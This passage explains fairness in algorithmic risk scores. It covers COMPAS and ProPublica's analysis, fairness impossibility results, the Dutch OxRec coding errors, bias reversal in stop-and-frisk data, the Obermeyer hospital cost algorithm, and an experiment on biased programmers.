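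If repeat offenders follow the same pattern, rearrest records miss more violent reoffending by Black defendants than by White defendants, but probably miss more drug reoffending by White defendants. COMPAS's general score is meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony, so both errors affect it. It is unclear which error is larger in Broward County, Florida, where the best-known test of COMPAS took place, because Florida was not among the 16 states and the police data leave out unreported crimes. Because the arrest rate for rape is low, a score trained on rearrests can also badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

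### ProPublica's test in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) brought COMPAS to wide public attention. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

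The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They had a full two years of information on 7,214 people, and treated every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
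| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

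Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge who sees a medium or high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be rearrested. It pointed to figures like those in the last row, which show that this likelihood was about the same for both races. Other critics of ProPublica found that each individual score from 1 to 10 also corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and White defendants. Chouldechova confirmed both sides' findings using ProPublica's data.

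### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by an identity, which holds for any method of sorting people into flagged and not flagged:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

| Symbol | Meaning for COMPAS |
|---|---|
| $p$ | the *base rate*, or the share of a group who are rearrested |
| PPV (positive predictive value) | of the people flagged, the share who are rearrested |
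| FNR (false negative rate) | of the people rearrested, the share who were not flagged |
| FPR (false positive rate) | of the people not rearrested, the share who were flagged |

To derive it, take a group of $N$ people, of whom $Np$ are rearrested. The program flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of those rearrested. For each of them, it also flags, on average, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people who are not rearrested, so the number of false alarms is $Np(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing this by $N(1-p)$, the number of people not rearrested, gives the false positive rate.

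Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those the program flags are rearrested (a PPV of 0.6), and it fails to flag 35 per cent of those who are rearrested (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are rearrested and the program flags 325 of them. Since these are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, the program also flags about 217 of the 500 people who are not rearrested, or 43 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so the program flags 260 of the 400 people who are rearrested and about 173 of the 600 who are not, or 29 per cent. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who are not rearrested are about one and a half times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

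Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or a no. They considered three plausible conditions for fairness. Among people given a 30 per cent risk, for example, 30 per cent in each group should reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

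The same limits apply to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition. Someone who had never seen COMPAS's code could therefore have predicted some gap in its error rates just by knowing that rates of recorded reoffending differed between the two races and that a flag implied about the same chance of recorded reoffending for both.

### What the base rates force and what people chose

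In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants were rearrested. Because these rates differed, a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates, but not necessarily the ones ProPublica found. It could have wrongly flagged equal shares of the Black and White defendants who were not rearrested if it had missed more of the Black defendants who were. Chouldechova calculates that it would have had to miss around 70 per cent of them instead of 28 per cent, which would have made it much less useful.

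Another option is to give up equal predictive value. If both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants together (32 per cent wrongly flagged and 37 per cent missed), about 67 per cent of flagged Black defendants would be rearrested and 56 per cent of flagged White ones. A county could aim for equal error rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that a judge who knew that a flag meant a different chance of rearrest for each group would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

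Choosing between these options is a moral decision that better programming cannot remove, though better prediction makes the trade-off less severe. If 90 per cent of the people flagged in the example above were rearrested, instead of 60 per cent, the false positive rates would fall from 43 to 7 per cent for one group and from 29 to 5 per cent for the other.

The base rate also depends partly on which offences the company chooses to predict. The outcome includes minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. Predicting only violent crime would give different base rates, which would depend less on how police enforce traffic and drug laws. The identity takes the recorded rates as given and holds even when police arrest one group more readily than another, so it doesn't rule out unequal policing as a cause of a gap in error rates.

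The choice of inputs may matter too. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, gender, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining difference may come from other questions, such as those about jobs or friends. Nobody outside the company could test this by changing one answer at a time, as the reporters in Rotterdam did, because they did not have the formula.

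Broward County chose to use the same test for men and women, although Northpointe sold a separate one for women. Among people with a high score, 47.5 per cent of women and 61.2 per cent of men were rearrested, so the same score indicated a lower risk for women. ProPublica chose the cut-off between low and medium risk, based on Northpointe's guidance that medium scores attract more interest from supervisors than low ones. Some critics thought the cut-off too low, but counting only high scores widens the racial gap in false positives from about two to one to three to one.

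### Matching the score with two facts

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS's secret formula predicted reoffending better than simple methods. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later study of the same question, the participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 65 per cent. Someone who guessed that nobody would be rearrested would have been right about 55 per cent of the people in ProPublica's table.

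Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It multiplied each by a weight, added the results and predicted a rearrest if the total was high enough. The formula was nearly as accurate as COMPAS with its 137 questions.

The secret code therefore probably adds little predictive value beyond what an outsider could get from public records. This weakens the argument that courts must accept secrecy to get accuracy. It also suggests that the records limit how well any method can predict rearrest. Some of the COMPAS questions may never have been meant to predict rearrest, since the tool also assesses defendants' needs, such as housing and treatment.

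But two equally accurate formulas can make wrong predictions about different people. A rival formula, however accurate, does not explain to a defendant why COMPAS gave a score of 8. The simple formula also has the same problem as arrest data, because convictions depend on whom the police catch.

### OxRec: a public formula and a faulty program

Outsiders can learn a lot about a risk tool without its code, as they did with COMPAS, but they can also miss things, as the Dutch probation services' tool, OxRec, shows. Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec, and its formula is public. It uses 13 facts about a person, including age, gender and drug use, to estimate the chance of a new offence within two years. Probation staff must consult it when they advise prosecutors and judges.

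The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the program in 2025 and found that it had not worked correctly since its introduction in 2018. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) describes three programming errors. The program swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who had not been in prison, so it underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for the others. It also classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, and for them the two errors cancelled out. Finally, it used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571, which made its risk estimates for people with drug problems too low.

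The inspectors estimated the effect by running the possible combinations of answers through the program and through a correct version. For offences of any kind, the program put about 21 per cent of cases in the wrong risk category, and two-thirds of those in one that was too low. For violent offences, it put about 6 per cent in the wrong category. These percentages also include the effect of some questionable decisions about the model, described below. The inspectorate did not investigate how much the wrong scores had changed probation officers' advice or the sentences.

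Publishing a formula is of limited use if nobody checks that the software follows it. The right formula had been published in a scientific journal, but for seven years nobody noticed that the program departed from it. The inspectors found the errors by reading the program's code, design documents and version history.

Besides the errors in its code, OxRec had a problem with its data. Its weights are based on data from Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch services also use it for suspects and people on probation. In a Dutch trial it predicted too much reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's result in the same way without changing the relative weights. It was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not than it had been in Sweden. The chance that someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who did not was 68 per cent in the Netherlands,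 compared with 75 per cent in Sweden. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

Changed definitions may explain part of the decline. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs changed, but the weights stayed the same. In the Swedish data, for example, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch services also count volunteering and looking after children.

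The services also wanted to leave out migration background, which the original formula used, so they gave everyone 30.75 per cent of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. This treats everyone alike on that input, but the other weights still come from a model that included it. The proper method is to retrain the model without the input so that all the weights adjust, and the services had been collecting suitable Dutch data since 2018. OxRec still uses income and a neighbourhood score, which the inspectorate warns could discriminate indirectly against people with a migration background.

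After the inspectorate's warning, the probation services began to correct the software. They later paused OxRec, intending to resume using it once they had made all the improvements.

### How the law treats risk scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his high COMPAS scores. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the formula was a trade secret.

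The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores, check the answers behind them and argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. OxRec makes the first part of this reasoning look weak. A Dutch prisoner could have confirmed that all 13 answers were correct and still received a wrong score, because the formula contained a mistake.

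The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score is not decisive. It is hard to see how a judge could separate that question from whether to imprison the offender, since an offender who cannot be supervised safely will usually go to prison.

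Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn judges in writing that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. At the time, the warnings also had to mention that nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings are accurate, but a judge cannot work out from them how much to adjust any particular score.

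The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt as examples. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also does not cover analysis that does not profile individuals, such as customs software that looks for smuggled goods along known trafficking routes.

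Because of the word "solely", tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis are generally legal, but they count as high-risk, like welfare systems, and must remain under human control. The inspectorate puts OxRec in this category and expects the rules to apply to it from 2030. It also questions how independent the human judgement is. Staff may depart from the score if they give reasons, but an internal podcast told them that their own judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

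The AI Act's ban and high-risk rules apply to OxRec only if it counts as AI. OxRec is a fixed formula with 13 inputs, and Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The inspectorate argues that OxRec meets the Act's definition. If courts disagreed, a simple formula could fall outside both sets of rules, even though Dressel and Farid needed only two inputs to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

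## Stop-and-frisk searches and hospital costs: how the choice of target changes the bias

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that under certain conditions, the more police officers discriminate against a group when deciding whom to search, the lower the risk scores that a model trained on those searches gives its members. They call this *bias reversal*. Critics of PredPol and COMPAS mostly feared the opposite effect, often called "bias in, bias out", in which software trained on the records of prejudiced people repeats their prejudice.

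### How biased searches can lower a group's score

Bias reversal depends on three conditions. First, the labels must be selective, meaning that the data show whether someone carried contraband, such as drugs or a weapon, only if an officer searched that person. Second, officers must search members of one group on weaker suspicion than they require for everyone else. Third, officers must notice things that are not in the records, such as nervous behaviour, that help them guess who is carrying contraband.

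Suppose 1,000 people from one group have records that look identical, but half have a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband and the other half have a 40 per cent chance. Only an officer on the street can tell the two halves apart. Fair officers search anyone whose risk they put at 30 per cent or more, so they search the 500 high-risk people and find contraband on 200. A model trained on these searches learns a risk of 40 per cent and applies it to all 1,000 people, because the records don't distinguish the two halves.

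Biased officers lower the search threshold for this group to 5 per cent. They search everyone in it and find contraband on 250 people, so the model learns a risk of 25 per cent. If the police then use a program to select anyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent for a search, a program trained on the fair searches will select the whole group, while one trained on the biased searches will select nobody in it.

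The lower figure is also the correct average for the group. The model overestimates risk when it learns from the fair officers' searches, because those officers used good judgement to choose people for reasons that the records did not contain. A correct score for one group can still be unfair to another. If a second group had the same mix of people but officers treated it fairly, the model would give it a risk of 40 per cent, although both groups carry contraband equally often.

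Rambachan and Roth claim that a program trained on unbiased searches would search at least as many Black people as one trained on biased searches, and would treat White people the same. They do not claim that the program trained on biased searches is fair, but anyone who thinks it is too harsh on Black people should think the program trained on unbiased searches is at least as bad.

Amsterdam's welfare model learned from caseworkers' investigations but erred in the opposite direction to the caseworkers. Bias reversal may explain this, though nobody has shown that the caseworkers investigated some groups on weaker grounds than others.

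### The same searches with a different target

The result changes if the programmer picks another target. Instead of contraband, the model could predict whether officers searched a person at all. Or the programmer could keep everyone in the data and count people whom nobody searched as having carried nothing. In the example, the three targets give these predictions:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it learns from | Fair officers | Biased officers |
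|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, if searched | people searched | 40% | 25% |
| A search | everyone | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | everyone | 20% | 25% |

The model inherits the officers' bias with either of the last two targets, and both kinds of target are common. Hiring software often imitates earlier hiring decisions, just as the program that sorted medical school applicants imitated earlier admissions decisions. In some medical applications, untested patients count as not having the disease.

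Software that counts the drug offences officers discover does something similar, since it treats an offence on an unpatrolled street as no offence. In the Oakland simulation, the forecasts followed earlier police attention. This does not conflict with bias reversal, because the simulation's records worked like the bottom row of the table rather than the top one.

The proof is short. Among people whose records look alike, let $p$ be a person's risk as the officer sees it, $c$ the normal bar for a search, and $\tau$ the amount by which biased officers lower the bar for one group. A model trained on the searches learns the average risk of the people who clear the bar:

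$$\text{predicted risk} = E[\,p \mid p \ge c - \tau\,]$$

When $\tau$ rises, any additional people officers search have a lower $p$ than everyone they were already searching, so the average $p$ among those searched falls or stays the same. The share of people searched and the share on whom officers find something can only rise or stay the same, which explains the other two rows. A small bias may have no effect. In the example, lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 per cent adds nobody, because nobody's risk lies between those figures.

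The argument holds only if the extra people searched are less likely to carry contraband than those whom officers would have searched anyway. Rambachan and Roth prove that it still holds when officers make random errors of judgement, provided the errors follow a fairly regular distribution such as a bell curve. It might fail if the errors are systematic. If officers rely on a stereotype, or judge one group less accurately than another, the extra people they search may be no less likely to carry contraband than the rest.

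### Hiring, and models that do not see race

Bias reversal can occur whether prejudice creates more records about a group, as with a police officer's searches, or fewer, as with an employer's hiring. Suppose half the Black applicants for a job have a 60 per cent chance of doing it well and the other half an 80 per cent chance, and only the interviewer can tell which are which. A fair manager who requires a 50 per cent chance hires them all, and a model trained on their later performance learns an average of 70 per cent. A prejudiced manager who requires a 75 per cent chance from Black applicants hires only the stronger half, so the model learns 80 per cent, an overestimate that favours the group.

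The same reasoning applies to affirmative action. If a manager lowers the hiring bar for a group to help it, the average performance of the people hired from that group falls, and a model trained on their performance will rate later applicants from the group lower.

These results describe a model with unlimited data, so Kroll and colleagues' warning about groups that a firm has rarely hired still applies.

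The theory also assumes that the model's inputs include each person's race, which the law may forbid. If other inputs reveal race almost perfectly, leaving it out changes nothing. Otherwise the benefit can go to the wrong people. Suppose 90 per cent of a city's White residents live in the north and 90 per cent of its Black residents in the south, and that the model's only input is the district. If biased officers do their extra searches on Black people in the north, the predicted risk falls for the north, where most residents are White. Removing race, which is usually meant to protect minorities, would in this case take away the one advantage that the biased searches had given them.

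### A simulation with New York police data

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme. Between 2008 and 2013, police recorded over 4 million pedestrian stops and more than 350,000 searches. The records include the person's age, gender, build and race, the time and place of the stop, whether the officer found contraband, and the reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object or behaviour that suggested a drug deal. The researchers withheld this reason from the final models so that it could represent information that only the officer sees.

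The researchers used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic White people and split these at random into two parts. On one part they fitted a formula that estimated the chance of finding contraband from inputs that included the officer's reason. They applied the formula to the other part and treated people whose estimated chance fell below a cut-off as if they had not been searched. By setting a lower cut-off for Black people than for White people, they could imitate officers with any degree of bias. Half of the people always counted as searched, but the Black share of that half ranged from 80 to 95 per cent.

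For each level of bias, the researchers trained a model on each of the three targets and measured the share of Black people in the top half of predicted risk. As the bias grew, this share fell when the model predicted contraband among those searched and rose with the other two targets.

The simulation shows that the effect appears with real people's characteristics and a limited amount of data. It does not show how New York's officers behaved, because the simulated officers follow the theory's rules by design. Part of the effect comes from a change in which White people were searched. The number of searches was fixed, so a lower threshold for searching Black people meant a higher one for White people, and only the more suspicious White people were still searched. This raises the predicted risk for White people and pushes Black people further down the ranking than the theorem alone implies.

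### False records and missing outcomes

The assumption most likely to fail is that the recorded outcome is true. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers do not fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against White people. In the example, biased officers search 1,000 people, 750 of whom are carrying nothing. If the officers falsely record contraband on a fifth of those 750, they add 150 false finds to the 250 real ones, and the predicted risk rises from 25 to 40 per cent, the same figure that fair officers produce. Any more false records would push it higher. Richardson and colleagues included planted evidence in the misconduct behind what they called dirty data, so this assumption seriously limits how far the result applies to police records.

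The direction of the error also mattered in a study of fraud detection. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) reports that inaccurate labels harmed a disadvantaged group when they raised its recorded fraud rate further, and helped it when they lowered that rate.

Selective labels are also a problem outside policing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on them in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, financial audits, wildlife conservation and social media moderation. A common remedy, similar to Ensign and colleagues' filter for patrol records, weights each case by one divided by its probability of entering the data.

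This does not help if officers act on information that isn't in the records. The fair officers in the example search half of a group whose records look identical, so every search gets a weight of two. Because the weights are equal, the predicted risk stays at 40 per cent.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) cites research showing that a system needs some exploration, meaning decisions made partly by chance, like the random hiring that Kroll and colleagues suggest. Suppose the fair officers also search a random 50 of the 500 people they would normally let go, and find contraband on about five. Each of these searches represents ten people, so the five finds count as 50. Together with the 200 from the ordinary searches, that makes 250 out of 1,000, the correct 25 per cent. The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If the officers happened to find contraband on two or eight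 people instead of five, the estimate would be 22 or 28 per cent.

Without such experiments, even a finished model's performance is uncertain. The fair officers found contraband on 200 people and left 500 unsearched, so their records are consistent with anywhere from 200 to 700 carriers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about a model's accuracy and fairness from incomplete data like these.

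### A hospital programme that predicted costs

A target can also mislead when the records are complete and correct. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, they use software to choose who takes part. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Unlike most outsiders, they had access to its inputs, target and scores, and knew what later happened to the patients.

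The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures, costs, age and sex, but not race. Its target was each patient's total medical cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

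Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list to see how many places in the programme this affected. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Yet the software did well at predicting costs, the task its designers had set. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the scores matched later costs would have found almost no racial difference. Northpointe used the same kind of test to defend COMPAS.

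The bias came from the gap between cost and need. Black patients cost more than White patients on average because they were sicker, but they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons for the lower spending. People without a car or childcare see a doctor less often, even when they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

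Unlike the New York search records, the hospital's records had no missing outcomes, and they listed every patient's costs correctly. The error came from treating those costs as a measure of illness, much as courts treat rearrest as a measure of reoffending.

### Retraining the model on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. The targets were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

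| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The model trained on illness was worse at finding the most expensive patients, but the patients it selected accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is the part that a programme of extra care might reduce.

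Illness is also an imperfect target, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits. If some of their conditions went undiagnosed, the model trained on illness still underestimates their needs.

Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat "biased data make biased systems" as a law. The patients, inputs and training method stayed the same, but the racial make-up of the top group changed with the designers' choice of target. In the stop-and-frisk example, that choice determines whether prejudice in the searches lowers or raises a group's score. In the hospital, it turned accurate cost records into a biased measure of need. Knowing that records come from an unequal society is not enough to predict which of these effects will occur. We also need to know what the model is meant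 to predict.

The choice of inputs also matters, especially when the target is poor. Designers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can backfire when the target is only a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Past spending, for example, helps to predict future spending. But of two patients with the same illnesses, the one who spent more last year may just have better access to care. A model that uses past spending will rank that patient higher, even though the other's need is just as great. Roughly, designers should drop an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the recorded outcome but not with the one that matters.

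They tested this on an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted costs. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race, sex and age. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. A hospital that has only costs to use as a target could therefore still reduce the bias by dropping some inputs. But designers usually can't check whether dropping an input helps, because they have no measure of the true outcome, so they have to rely on what they know about how the records came about.

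### What happened to the scores

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build a better measure of health into a later version.

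The company, identified as Optum in press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, was more defensive in public. It said it appreciated the researchers' work but called their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to consider the cost model alongside other things, above all the doctor's expertise. The hospital's own records give this defence little support, since they show that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Among the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the sickest among them 26.9 per cent.

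Regulators in New York told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), a consultancy that also sells risk scores, tested its own models for the same kind of bias. Obermeyer said that the problem was not limited to one company. After advising dozens of health providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health system.

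A US rule published in the Federal Register (2024) explicitly covers such tools in a section on software that supports decisions about patient care. According to *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, CustomsMobile's February 2026 copy of that section, health organisations covered by the rule must not discriminate through these tools. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

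The duty to search for risky tools is a poor fit for the cost algorithm, whose inputs did not include race. A hospital would have had to examine the algorithm because it used age and sex, but a list of inputs would not have drawn attention to the target. The general ban on discrimination applies whether the bias comes from the inputs or the target, but a hospital can obey it only if it knows that its software discriminates.

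In June 2026, the US health department announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect after a federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity (HHS, 2026). But Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist wants the executives who buy the software to demand more information from vendors and check for bias before signing a contract.

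Such a check can be done with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used the hospital case to test a method for comparing possible targets. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to identify which of the three targets would produce the least bias.

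## An experiment with 400 engineers: biased data or biased programmers

The hospital software was biased because its makers chose a poor target, and nothing suggests that they were prejudiced against Black patients. Another explanation for biased software is that programmers, most of whom come from a few social groups, write their own prejudices into the code. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this against the explanation that the data are at fault. About 400 machine learning engineers each built a model for the same task, and the researchers randomly assigned the data each engineer received.

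### The task and the four groups

The engineers predicted people's scores in a mathematics test from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer trained a model on a sample from an OECD survey of adult skills and used it to predict the scores of 20,000 other respondents, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew everyone's true score, including those of people an employer might never have hired, so they avoided the problem of selective labels.

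About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31 per cent had worked as software engineers for a well-known company. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience, whom the researchers hired online.

| Group | Training data | Help |
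|---|---|---|
| 1 | realistic gaps in who was sampled | none |
| 2 | no such gaps | none |
| 3 | the same gaps as group 1 | a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | the same gaps as group 1 | the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for such gaps |

The gaps worked against women. In their registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the flawed sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Suppose five of ten women would score 300 and the other five 240, for an average of 270. If the sample includes all five low scorers but only one high scorer, a model will learn an average of 250 for women, although every score in the data is correct.

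Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards. Some students had to reach a higher accuracy to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement. To check for direct discrimination, the researchers had the finished models score pairs of candidates who differed only in gender, much as the reporters in Rotterdam changed one trait at a time.

### What made the predictions less biased

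Most of the bias came from the training data. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to the rewards, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more. For example, if flawed data led to predictions for women that were 12 points too low, and good data reduced the error to 3 points, 6 of the 9 points gained would come from the data alone and 3 from the extra effort.

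This makes it hard to divide the blame between data and programmers. In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on a talk by Cowgill, Klein (2020) writes that both affected the outcome because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. An employer who gave engineers good data but no incentive to work hard would get only part of the benefit.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test measures how readily people link, for example, men with careers. These results do not rule out such differences. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could reveal little about them.

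Engineers of the same gender tended to make the same mistakes, especially men. Averaging two models helps more when their errors are unrelated. If each model is typically wrong by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically wrong by 9.5 points. With uncorrelated errors, the figure is 7.1. Mixed-gender teams could therefore produce more accurate predictions even if no member is less biased than the others. But if both models rate women 5 points too low, their average will also rate women 5 points too low. The finding is easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the study.

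The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter. Suppose three engineers predict 220, 240 and 260 for a woman whose true score is 250. Their average is 10 points too low. If a reminder leads them to predict 235, 240 and 245 instead, the typical error shrinks, but the average is still 10 points too low.

Technical advice had mixed results. Engineers who understood the paper reduced the bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and the group's models were worse overall than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers could randomise who received the paper but not who understood it, so the engineers who understood it may have succeeded partly because they were better engineers to begin with.

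### How far the result reaches

The finding that data mattered most depends partly on how badly the researchers skewed the data. If they had left out fewer high-scoring women, the data would have caused less bias, and differences between engineers would have mattered relatively more. The experiment compares one flaw in the data with the ordinary variation among one set of engineers, so it doesn't establish a general ratio between the effects of data and the effects of engineers.

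The experiment also covers only one kind of flaw. Its test scores were accurate, whereas police records can contain false outcomes as well as gaps. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty potential sources of bias, from the reading researchers do before a project to the way they publish the results.

The engineers had less influence over their systems than many programmers do. The researchers had already chosen the target, the kind of decision that nearly doubled the Black share of the top group in the hospital case. They had also chosen which survey respondents went into each sample. In a company, someone on the development team might have chosen the convenient sample, and it would be odd to blame that choice on the data rather than the people.

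The rewards also discouraged bias, because the researchers graded the models on a representative group of people and an engineer whose model underrated women lost marks. Employers often test a model on data with the same gaps as the training data, so nobody is penalised for leaving the bias in place. Prejudice, or simple indifference, might have more effect under those conditions. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to the setting.

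### A blurred picture of Barack Obama

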